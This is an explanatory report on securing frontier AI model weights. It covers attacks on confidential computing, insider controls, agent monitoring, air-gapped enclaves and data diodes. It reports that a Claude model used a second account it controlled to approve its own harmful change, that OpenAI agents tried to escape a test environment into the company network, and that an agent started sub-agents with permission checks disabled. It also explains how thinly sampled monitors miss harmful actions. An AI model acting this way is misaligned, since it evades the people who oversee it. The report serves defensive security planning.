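The stolen key does more damage than reading one machine's memory would, because it can sign false attestations for any other computer. A thief could buy a server of the same model, extract its key, and use it to certify that an unprotected computer was running a laboratory's approved software. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while running the work with no protection. A key service that accepted any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor would send this thief the key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still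 need a way to reach the key service and a copy of the encrypted file.

Laboratories can close this route fairly easily. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to specific processors known to be in secure locations. A laboratory that knows the identity of every server it uses can list them, which makes a key from a server bought elsewhere useless. The remaining danger is someone who can open a listed server, such as a technician or a bribed employee of the cloud company.

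A full repair needs new processors. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the encryption with every write and resisted this kind of attack. But it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel adopted the deterministic method to raise that limit to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption method in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on reducing the damage from physical attacks, describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic.

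Both manufacturers consider attackers with physical access out of scope for their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. This position may be reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about other tenants, but it doesn't suit RAND's upper security levels, which according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic require protection against physical attack.

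### Attacks from software

Some attacks need no physical access. In a side-channel attack, an intruder infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing, power use or changes in encrypted memory. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights from changes in encrypted memory. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) cites five papers on side channels in Intel's TDX. They include TDXdown, which lets the server interrupt a protected virtual machine after every instruction to see what it is doing, and a method for measuring power use remotely.

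Attackers can also steal attestation secrets using software alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one such attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers exploited a firmware flaw to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but a laboratory that rents whatever servers are available may still get one, so its key service should reject processor types known to be vulnerable to such attacks.

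These attacks generally take more skill than reading the memory of an unprotected host, which requires only root access. Confidential computing therefore still makes theft considerably harder, especially for criminals and for insiders without hardware expertise. A state with years to prepare could use one of the published attacks or find its own.

### Why the accelerator still depends on the processor

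The interposers don't fit the accelerators' own memory, which manufacturers build into the same package as the chip. A large model's weights are in that memory most of the time. But they pass through the processor's protected memory on the way to the accelerator, and in most current systems the accelerator also relies on the processor for its security.

Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the processor's protected environment to isolate their memory and verify the code that runs on them. If an attacker breaks into that environment, the accelerator can't protect the weights by itself. The SL5 draft requires accelerators that can block the host's access to their memory, whatever software the host runs, and that check every program's signature before running it. The accelerators should also keep their keys in a separate secure component, and detect tampering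 and respond to it, perhaps by erasing the data.

Ascend-CC, a research design published in 2024, shows that some of this protection is possible. It removes the host processor from the set of trusted components, and the accelerator's firmware checks the order of its tasks. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take manufacturers years to develop, so laboratories have to ask for them while a chip is still being designed.

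NVIDIA's next platform, Vera Rubin, closes only part of the gap. NVIDIA describes it as the first protected environment to cover a whole rack. That is 72 accelerators in the main model, compared with up to eight in a Blackwell server. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system encrypts data on the fast links between chips. However, CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* reports that the rack-scale protection relies on a confidential computing feature of NVIDIA's own Vera processor. The accelerators therefore apparently still depend on a processor, although NVIDIA now designs both.

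Vera also uses a different type of memory, LPDDR5X, so the published interposers wouldn't work on it without changes. That would hinder a hobbyist, but it doesn't mean the encryption is stronger.

### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the performance loss looks small, but their comparison was careful and they also report the unfavourable results. The table combines their figures with those of Chrapek and colleagues for older hardware.

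| Hardware | Work | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intel processor with TDX or SGX, no accelerator | Answering questions | Under 10% of throughput |
| Two Intel processors with TDX | Answering questions | 12–24% |
| NVIDIA H100 (Hopper) | Answering questions | 4–8% of throughput |
| NVIDIA B200 (Blackwell), well configured | Answering questions | About 1–3% of throughput |
| One B200, unmodified software | Answering questions | 34–39% of throughput |
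| Eight B200s | Training at 16 bits | Steps take 11–13% longer |
| Eight B200s | Training at 8 bits | Steps take 24% longer |

The H100 and B200 tests used different models and software, so the improvement may not come entirely from the newer chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the H200, which came between them, had the same bottleneck as the H100 in transferring data between processor and accelerator. The slowdown was large for small batches and short inputs and shrank as batches and inputs grew. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which unprotected machines were also faster at swapping one model for another. A service that keeps one model loaded avoids that slowdown.

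The calculations themselves run at almost full speed on the B200. The delay comes from the encrypted channel through which the processor gives the accelerator its instructions. Each instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of 12.25. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step, in which it produced one token for each of eight users. The expected delay was

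185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

Asad and Grunseid found that protection added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, reducing output from 1,772 tokens a second to 1,179. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole step once and submitting it as a single instruction. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

The 34–39 percent loss instead arose because protection made the accelerator wait while the processor read back each new token. A software change that moves this work into the background reduced the loss to less than 1 percent, but common serving programs didn't yet include it as standard. A laboratory that tries confidential computing with unmodified software could easily conclude that it is too slow to be practical.

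Encrypting the links between accelerators reduces their bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent. This has little effect when a model writes long answers, because most of the time goes into other work. On eight B200s, performance fell by about 14 percent for 256-token answers and 1 percent for 2,048-token answers. Training slows more because the accelerators exchange data throughout, and better software won't remove this part of the overhead.

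The training figures come from a single server, and a frontier run uses thousands. NVIDIA's protected mode blocks direct (RDMA) transfers between accelerators on different hosts. The data must instead pass through both hosts' processors over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per accelerator. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect of protected mode on training across hosts, so 11 to 13 percent is best read as a minimum for large-scale training. A new standard called TDISP would let accelerators and network adapters join the protected environment directly and should restore fast transfers, but the hardware and drivers they tested didn't yet support it.

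The same restriction affects some large inference services, which process a customer's question on one machine and generate the answer on another. They would have to redesign how the machines exchange data or stop splitting the work between them.

### A fixed service and a changing experiment

Attestation suits an inference service because the program that loads and runs a model seldom has to change. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend writing this program to work with many models and contain no secrets. The developer can then publish the source code, have several parties review it, and use the same fingerprint for months. Each new model has to be supplied as a new encrypted file, but the program may not need to change.

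Research code can change every hour, and every change produces a different fingerprint. If 200 researchers each run five new versions a day and each version takes half an hour to review, the laboratory would need 500 hours of review a day, or more than 60 full-time reviewers. The researchers would also spend much of their time waiting.

Two shortcuts would defeat the purpose of approving programs. If the laboratory automatically approved whatever a researcher submitted, an intruder with that researcher's account could submit a program that copies the weights. If it approved a general environment that runs any script, such as a Python interpreter, the fingerprint would stay the same no matter what the script did.

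Researchers would also lose some of their tools. Engineers use detailed profiling and precise timers on the accelerator to find out why a training run is slow, but NVIDIA's protected mode disables both because an attacker could use them as side channels. Studying a model's internal workings is even harder to fit into the scheme, because researchers need to get data out of the protected memory in forms that nobody specified in advance.

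The SL5 draft requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs in a weight enclave. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether strict checks on what the accelerators execute are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Such checks may be easiest for a large training run, since its code should change much less often once the run starts. Researchers could develop that code on small models outside the enclave, where a theft would matter less, and submit only the final version for review.

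Until a laboratory can do this, confidential inference protects only some copies of its weights. If researchers train a model on an ordinary cluster, its checkpoints exist there unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two ways to deal with this. The laboratory can train inside a protected environment from the start, or it can harden the training machines as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready. Destroying them is feasible now, but researchers then have to do any later work on the model inside the protected environment.

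## Connected laboratories: combined defences, insiders and AI agents

Researchers who adjust a model or study its internal workings usually need it unencrypted, on a cluster they can log in to from their desks. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out the defences a laboratory should combine to protect weights under these conditions. Its 262 controls address 31 methods of attack that RAND considers highly feasible, and are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, not states. RAND thinks a laboratory could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months. That would mean adding one or two every working day, so the estimate is realistic only for a company that already has many of them.

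RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue US government agencies use to choose protections for their computer systems. The catalogue's main families of controls fall into four types of measure.

| Kind of measure | Families in NIST's catalogue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Configuration management, system and information integrity | Letting only approved programs run |
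| Boundary | System and communications protection | Blocking outbound connections by default |
| Identity | Access control, identification and authentication | Giving each account only the rights it needs |
| Personnel | Personnel security, awareness and training | Screening people before they get access |

Host-level hardening and perimeter defence in the strict sense cover only part of what a connected laboratory needs, because other families of controls deal with logs, suppliers, buildings and portable media. Much of what these two defences leave out concerns people they are supposed to let in.

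### How the controls depend on each other

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls from its much larger security programme. Anthropic has withheld some of its caveats about them, so the last column below gives only the gaps that follow from how each control works.

| Control | Kind | Who might still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | Host | Someone who misuses an approved program |
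| Staff log in with physical security keys that work only on the genuine site | Identity | An intruder who takes over the laptop after login |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | Identity and host | An intruder who controls one of those devices |
| Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | Identity | An intruder who is quick, or who waits for the next login |
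| A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Identity | Two conspirators, or one thief and a careless approver |
| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations | Boundary | Anyone working from an approved location |
| Barriers separate more and less sensitive environments | Boundary | An account with rights on both sides |
| Nobody can write weights to cloud storage outside the perimeter | Boundary | Someone who uses another way out |
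| Rate limits slow outgoing data | Boundary | A patient thief, or one with a portable drive |
| Automated tools look for anomalies in central logs | Monitoring | Someone whose theft resembles normal work |

Several of these controls are weak without the others. Even with an hourly login, a 10 Gb/s line can carry 4.5 terabytes between logins, more than twice the size of the example model. Capping outgoing data at 1 Mb/s reduces that to 450 megabytes. Rejecting requests from outside the approved network makes a stolen login useless on the thief's own computer, so the thief has to work through a company device, where the software restrictions and logs apply.

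Only one of the ten is purely a host control, and it protects employees' devices, not the servers that hold the weights. Anthropic soon began hardening the servers too. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its own staff were using so many autonomous agents. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic set its clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify each other's identity. It also tightened the isolated environments in which jobs run, retired old configurations and shared services, and collected more information from each host about unexpected behaviour.

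### The thief with a valid account

A researcher who works on the company's best model every day could decide to sell it. The researcher would log in from an approved laptop with the right security key, so the gateway would admit the connection. The hardened host would run the researcher's job because it is authorised. A zero-trust system would check the person, the device and the file, and allow access because the researcher has permission to read that file on that device. The researcher would then have the weights in memory, even though all these defences had worked as intended.

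An outsider can get into the same position. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces the routes RAND identified in 2024, including bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job at the company, and access the organisation itself approved. Bribery and extortion require an existing employee, while placing a candidate requires only a good application. An intruder who secretly controls a researcher's laptop is also hard to distinguish from the researcher.

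The two main security standards for connected laboratories differ on insiders. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop them. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards exclude sophisticated insiders from their scope, and Anthropic defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access to them. Because the definition is based on access rather than skill, it covers nearly everyone whose job involves the weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

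Outbound controls still work against a researcher with valid access, because an egress cap slows any transfer, whoever starts it. Beyond these controls, the laboratory has to limit what one person can do alone and improve its chances of detecting an attempt to steal the weights.

### Fewer people with less access

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires, and only for as long as the work requires it. Many companies limit what each account can access but forget to limit how long the access lasts. If a researcher needs the weights for five hours a week but has permanent access, someone who steals the researcher's credentials could take the weights at any time in the 168-hour week. If the researcher has to switch on access for each session, it is open for about 3 percent of that time. This helps much more against stolen credentials than against a researcher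 who wants to steal the weights, because the researcher can choose when to switch on access.

Anthropic reported that its April effort reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. A year earlier, in 2025, NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that the company was introducing several clearance levels, permissions for each role, training about insider risk and rewards for reporting risks internally.

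OpenAI has restricted what its researchers may know as well as which files they may open. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times article, describes the "information tenting" that OpenAI introduced in the summer of 2024. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in a shared office. Staff needed a registered fingerprint to enter some rooms, and OpenAI kept much of its technology on systems disconnected from other networks.

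Tents protect ideas more than they protect weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their scheme for protecting research insights around compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the part of the work they need. Weights need less drastic restrictions, because a laboratory can let everyone discuss a model while allowing only a few people to read its weight file.

Access restrictions also hinder research, though the effect is hard to measure. A researcher who can't open another team's checkpoint can't reproduce its results or notice its mistakes. People also change projects often and need new permissions each time. If getting them takes a week, managers will be tempted to grant more access than anyone needs, and after a few years access may be as broad as it was before the restrictions. Somebody has to remove old permissions regularly, and researchers will notice this work only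 when they lose a permission they were still using.

### Approval by a second person

Two-person approval, which Anthropic included in its first ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, guards more directly against insiders. A researcher requests access to certain weights, and the system grants it only if a colleague reviews and approves the request, so one dishonest employee is no longer enough to steal them.

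How much this helps depends on who may approve. Suppose 200 researchers can ask for the weights, and each has a 0.5 percent chance in a given year of turning thief or losing control of an account. These numbers are only for illustration. Without a second approval, the chance that somebody is in a position to take the weights that year is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63 percent

If any of the 200 can approve a colleague's request, a theft needs at least two compromised people, and the chance falls to about 26 percent. If only ten designated approvers outside the group can do it, at least one of those ten has to be compromised too:

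0.63 × (1 − 0.995^10) ≈ 3 percent

The small group is much safer, but its members will have a lot of requests to read. The calculation assumes that an honest approver refuses every malicious request. If honest approvers let through one in ten malicious requests, the 3 percent rises to 9 percent, and most of the remaining risk comes from carelessness rather than collusion.

Some evidence suggests that careless review is normal. Anthropic found that when its employees had to approve commands written by coding agents, their review was weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Its explanation was that people stop being cautious because nearly all such reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically. Requests for weights are rarer and more serious than an agent's commands, but an approver who has seen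 many honest requests will probably read the next one less carefully too. A laboratory could counter this by occasionally sending a fake malicious request and checking whether anyone refuses it.

The approver also has to be a different person, not just a different account. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 proposed a harmful change to an outside software project, then used a second account under its control to approve it. Tying each approval to a physical key that somebody has to touch would make this much harder.

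The main drawback for researchers is waiting for approval. Approvers need time to read a program and understand what it will do with the weights. Without that understanding, they can check only whether the request sounds reasonable. Laboratories can save time by approving a whole project for a month instead of each job, but this also gives a thief a month to work. They also need an emergency procedure for when a service fails and the only approver on duty can't be reached, and an intruder may try to create such an emergency.

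Guo and Tomlinson likewise recommend that data centres require a person's final approval for critical actions. Their example is releasing a model that nobody has cleared for customers. That is a different danger, but the same mechanism could control copies of the weights.

### The workstation

A managed workstation is a computer that the laboratory configures and its user can't freely change. It matters because a stolen identity is easiest to use from an employee's laptop. Approved-software rules stop ordinary malicious programs from starting, however they arrived. Physical security keys defeat fake login pages because the key checks the site's address and gives a fake site nothing an attacker could use on the real one.

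Rules about which programs may run are hardest to apply to the people who most need access to weights. An accountant can use the same dozen programs for years, but a researcher writes new ones every day and runs them through an interpreter such as Python. Approving Python would let every Python script run, which is the same problem as with attestation. Blocking it would leave the researcher unable to work on the laptop.

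A sensible compromise is to keep research code off the laptop and run it in an isolated environment on the cluster, which the researcher views through a remote window. The laptop then needs only a few approved programs, and the weights never reach it. Researchers can no longer work offline, and they may have to wait for the support team before trying a new tool. An insider can still photograph the screen, but copying a trillion weights that way is impractical.

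### When a trusted supplier brings in the intruder

An outsider can gain an employee's access without stealing a password by poisoning software that the employee installs. Researchers install packages from public collections, these packages install others, and all of them run with the researcher's permissions. In the torchtriton attack of December 2022, the attackers published a malicious package with the same name as a component that test versions of PyTorch needed. The standard Python installer fetched the malicious public package instead of the real one. The package then collected files such as SSH keys and sent them out through DNS lookups.

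The package got through the boundary because a researcher had requested it, and approved-software rules would probably have allowed it too, since it ran inside Python. A default-deny rule that also covered DNS would have kept the stolen keys from leaving. This is a strong argument for controlling outbound traffic even at a laboratory that trusts all its employees.

Such attacks have become more ambitious. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* described a wave of attacks in 2026 on software that the AI industry uses. The attackers inserted backdoors into developers' computers, and Google's threat researchers linked one of the largest attacks to North Korea. Hackers also stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic.

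A laboratory can require its machines to install software only from its own collection of reviewed packages. It records the hash of each package, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. This stops an attacker from replacing a package after its hash is recorded, but not from poisoning it beforehand. Waiting a couple of weeks before accepting a new version gives others time to notice a problem. This delay is dangerous for urgent security patches, so someone has to decide quickly which new versions are fixes and which can wait. Researchers also have to wait for features that their competitors are already using.

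A more radical remedy is to replace outside software with internal versions. Anthropic is doing this, with Claude helping to write the replacements, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This removes suppliers that an attacker could corrupt. But many more people have looked for flaws in widely used packages than will look for them in a new internal one, and an AI system that writes so much of the laboratory's software becomes a kind of supplier itself.

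Suppliers' workers can also have access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic learned from an outside tip in April 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had used a flaw to obtain an API key, a password for programs, and had then used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took any weights, because an API key lets its holder put questions to a model but not read its parameters. Vetting was weaker, since only the vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had worked through them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

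### Agents with credentials

AI agents are programs in which a model carries out a task by itself, running commands and calling other systems. To be useful inside a laboratory, they need access to accounts, files and sometimes the weights. Guo and Tomlinson therefore class them as insiders, along with employees, contractors and administrators, but say little about what to do differently.

Unlike a human insider, an agent can take thousands of actions in an hour, and a company may run thousands of agents. The threat of dismissal or prison, which companies rely on to deter employees, does not deter an agent. An outsider may also be able to hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. However, the laboratory can monitor and test agents more closely than its employees would accept. It can record everything an agent does,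 check each action before it happens, and test the same agent in a thousand staged situations.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their test environment and into other parts of the company's network before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a smaller accident on a more sensitive machine. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring the employee's use of AI or the additional agents, so it learned of the problem from the missing jobs. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had copied a file instead of deleting jobs, there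 might have been no visible sign of it.

The simplest mistake is to let an agent work under its user's account. The agent then has all the user's rights, and its actions can't be told apart from the user's in the logs. An agent should have its own identity, with access only to the files for one task, and only until that task ends. It also doesn't need to hold the credentials it uses. In its advice to outside evaluators, Anthropic recommends keeping API keys outside the agent's environment. A small separate program can add the key to each permitted request, so the agent never has a key it could use elsewhere.

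Monitoring agents is harder than recording them, because they produce more than people could read. In early 2026, Anthropic had a model check at least 10 percent of the code edits and commands in its coding tool for more than 90 percent of employees. The model caught 91 to 100 percent of the attacks in each of three staged sets. In normal use it raised about 10,000 alarms a week. A second model filtered out common false alarms and summarised the remaining alarms, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the filtering, which could have discarded a real attack along with the false alarms.

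By August there were two monitors with very uneven coverage. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives a rate of 25 percent for consequential actions by common coding agents, but 0.2 percent for most other internal traffic in which models used tools. If a monitor samples each request independently at a rate *s*, the chance that it looks at one or more of an agent's *n* harmful requests is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

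A monitor that samples 25 percent of requests has a 94 percent chance of checking at least one of ten harmful requests. If it samples 0.2 percent, the chance falls to 2 percent, and it is only 18 percent even with a hundred harmful requests. The monitor must then still recognise the request as harmful. Both monitors also worked after the event, when a theft might already have been over.

Logs also went unread during tests by outside evaluators. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office noted that the first of several incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter is hostile, but these dates come from the company's own reply. Anthropic maintains that its internal security didn't contribute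 to the incidents because they took place on other organisations' systems.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. In its high-risk tests, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into permitted and suspicious) now works in real time. Anthropic says that if an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects weights much better than reviewing a larger sample of logs afterwards. But false alarms will stop some legitimate work, and researchers who lose a long experiment to one will want a way to switch the classifier off.

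### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. A Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter and said Reuters could not verify it. The published accounts don't identify the assessors or make clear whether they used RAND's short list from 2024 or the 262 controls from August. A company could satisfy the short list and still have months of work left on the 262 controls.

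The rating is still plausible. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2, so the rating would fit an advance of about one level in a year and a half. Under RAND's own timetable, a laboratory that started in August would have until at least February.

Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, told the Financial Times that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against China. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Rosen thinks stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow development. Rosen also wants the government to share classified threat assessments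 and expertise. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Neither company disputed the rating in its reply, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic agreed that defending against states needs more investment and called it a matter of national security that requires companies and government to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account, notes that there is no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

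### What the work has cost

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how many staff its security work required. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during the effort that began in April, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to product work, and most had done so by early summer. Nolan (2026) reports that after the incidents in July, Anthropic paused training for several weeks and OpenAI paused it for two. Anthropic describes a narrower pause, covering only the riskier environments in which its unreleased models learn by trial and error.

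The largest disruption was a delay to model training. In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved to security, alignment and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were following. The company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its systems. Outsiders can't tell whether that number is reassuring or alarming without knowing how serious the issues were, though Amodei thinks AI tools are finding flaws on this scale across the industry. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It may last longer if the work isn't good enough by January, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

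Amodei puts the lead of American models over Chinese ones at six to 12 months. Six weeks is roughly 12 to 23% of that lead, while a successful theft could wipe out all of it. If the lead were all that mattered, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a theft by roughly 12 to 23 percentage points. That would be a large reduction for six weeks' work, but not an absurd one for a company that expects states to try to steal its weights and admits that it couldn't reliably stop them. The comparison also understates the case for the delay, because it leaves out any harm a thief might do with the weights and the fact that part of the delay goes to making the model itself safer.

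Anthropic has set up new, highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. A company spokesperson quoted by ynet mentioned strict limits on the computers used for development, which may refer to the same clusters. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithms as well as its weights, so the restrictions will probably affect many researchers who never work with a finished model.

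## Disconnected facilities: air-gapped enclaves and one-way links

A laboratory that wants to keep its weights from a leading state can go beyond restricted clusters and air-gap its research network, leaving it with no network connection to the outside. The most detailed plan for this is the SL5 draft of March 2026. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, developed it with security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. NIST (2026) put the draft on the programme of a workshop on data-centre security, alongside RAND's SL3 controls.

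Thiergart and colleagues designed their plan for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The plan depends on this because customers could not connect to the network. A company that also sold access would need another copy on less protected machines, and a thief would target that copy instead.

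### An inner and an outer boundary

The outer boundary surrounds the whole research network, which can cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The weight enclaves are inside this boundary. They hold the protected models and every system that reads their weights, whether to train a model, answer questions or study how it works. Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped too, but they use the term loosely, because each enclave keeps a narrow link to the research network so that programs and questions can enter and answers can leave. Hardware limits the link's outgoing rate.

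Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may join two enclaves directly. The weights therefore never travel over a long cable that somebody could tap.

Other research traffic does travel between sites. It passes through two encryptors from different manufacturers at each end of a link, so the data is encrypted twice. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one product, the chance of knowing one in both is 0.25 percent, provided the flaws are independent. They may not be, since two manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same encryption software.

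The second encryptor also makes the link less reliable. Each link has four encryptors, and each should block all traffic when it fails. If each works 99.9 percent of the time, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. The draft does not specify how to provide backups.

Every machine and terminal on the network must be in a room built to the standards that American intelligence agencies use for classified work. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind them. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. If sensitive material is not locked away when an alarm sounds, guards must respond within five minutes.

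### A researcher's day inside

The researcher who wanted to train a model further on medical questions would have to work quite differently here.

1. The medical questions go to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software screens them for content designed to corrupt a model, and people review whatever it flags.
2. The researcher goes to one of the shielded rooms and sits down at a wired terminal. Working from home is impossible.
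3. The researcher writes and debugs the training program on the wider research network, with a less sensitive model. Unreviewed code may run there, but only in confined environments with few privileges.
4. Staff test the finished program and sign it. The draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so the researcher can't log in and try things out.
5. Two people authorise the use of the weights. At least one must have the highest level of clearance.
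6. The signed program enters the enclave. The accelerators check its signature and run it, and the new checkpoint stays inside.
7. A summary of the results comes back over the narrow link.

If a small mistake crashes the program in the enclave, the researcher has to repeat the testing and signing, which can take a day each time.

The narrow link also causes delay. If 200 researchers share 1 Mb/s equally, each gets 5,000 bits a second. At that rate, a page of text arrives in about five seconds, but 10 megabytes of charts take almost four and a half hours. Researchers would soon do most of their analysis inside the enclave, so there would be more programs to review.

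AI tools may make up for some of the lost speed, because the laboratory can run its own models on the disconnected network. Staff at most other air-gapped organisations would have to give up such tools.

### Why the machines still need hardening

An enclave is the strictest perimeter proposed for weights, and it also places the heaviest demands on individual machines. It blocks every program not on an approved list. Its accelerators must protect the weights from their own hosts, which current accelerators can't fully do. They must also reject unsigned firmware even if an intruder controls the host. Before two accelerators exchange data, each must prove its identity to the other without relying on either host.

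These demands make sense because an air gap removes only the easiest ways in. An attacker who gets in through a tampered component or a bribed technician is already behind both boundaries, so only defences on the machines themselves can stop the attack.

### A data centre that only answers questions

A facility that never trains models is easier to isolate. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that only run finished models. Their software is fixed, so nobody has to review new research code every day. The design divides each facility into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction.

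A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has nothing to send light back with, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. But this also rules out TCP, which relies on acknowledgements from the receiver. The sender has to transmit without knowing what arrived. A 1-gigabyte file fills about 685,000 packets of the size used earlier, and if one packet in a million goes missing, the chance of an incomplete file is

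1 − e^(−0.685) ≈ 50 percent

Sending every packet twice cuts this to less than one in a million, if losses are independent.

A model that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so it needs at least two diodes. Questions come in through one and answers leave through the other, and a program at each diode checks their format. Outsiders can't connect to the machine that sends the answers, because its only outside link carries data outwards. An intruder who takes over the machine that receives the questions can't send anything back through that diode. Stolen data has to leave through the same diode as the answers, so the laboratory can concentrate its rate limit and checks there.

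Diodes don't stop an attacker who can both submit questions and read the answers. A malicious question might exploit a flaw in the software that runs the model, and the attacker could then extract the weights in small pieces through the answers. This is presumably one reason RAND also wants formally verified protocols between the separate parts. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program follows its specification for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs tried. The proof is easier to produce and maintain for a small program that never changes. It doesn't help if the specification is wrong or somebody has tampered with the hardware.

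Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, list the compromises in what appears to be an earlier stage of the same design. Users have to accept delays and intermittent service. The facility restricts physical deliveries and has as few people on site as possible. Comer and Young see limited promise in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, so they removed every step and feature the facility could do without.

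These compromises explain why RAND recommends the design only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Batching questions and waiting for the answers is workable for an intelligence agency with a few hundred users, but not for a company with millions of customers. The design also protects a model only once it arrives, so it doesn't help if somebody already copied a checkpoint during training.

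According to RAND, laboratories could build such a facility now with proven technology. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, had earlier written that no existing facility or plan would allow full use of frontier models while defending them against the most capable states. The two claims are compatible because the new design gives up much of that use. Nevo had also recommended starting with small pilots that run models but don't train them.

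### Air gaps that protect something else

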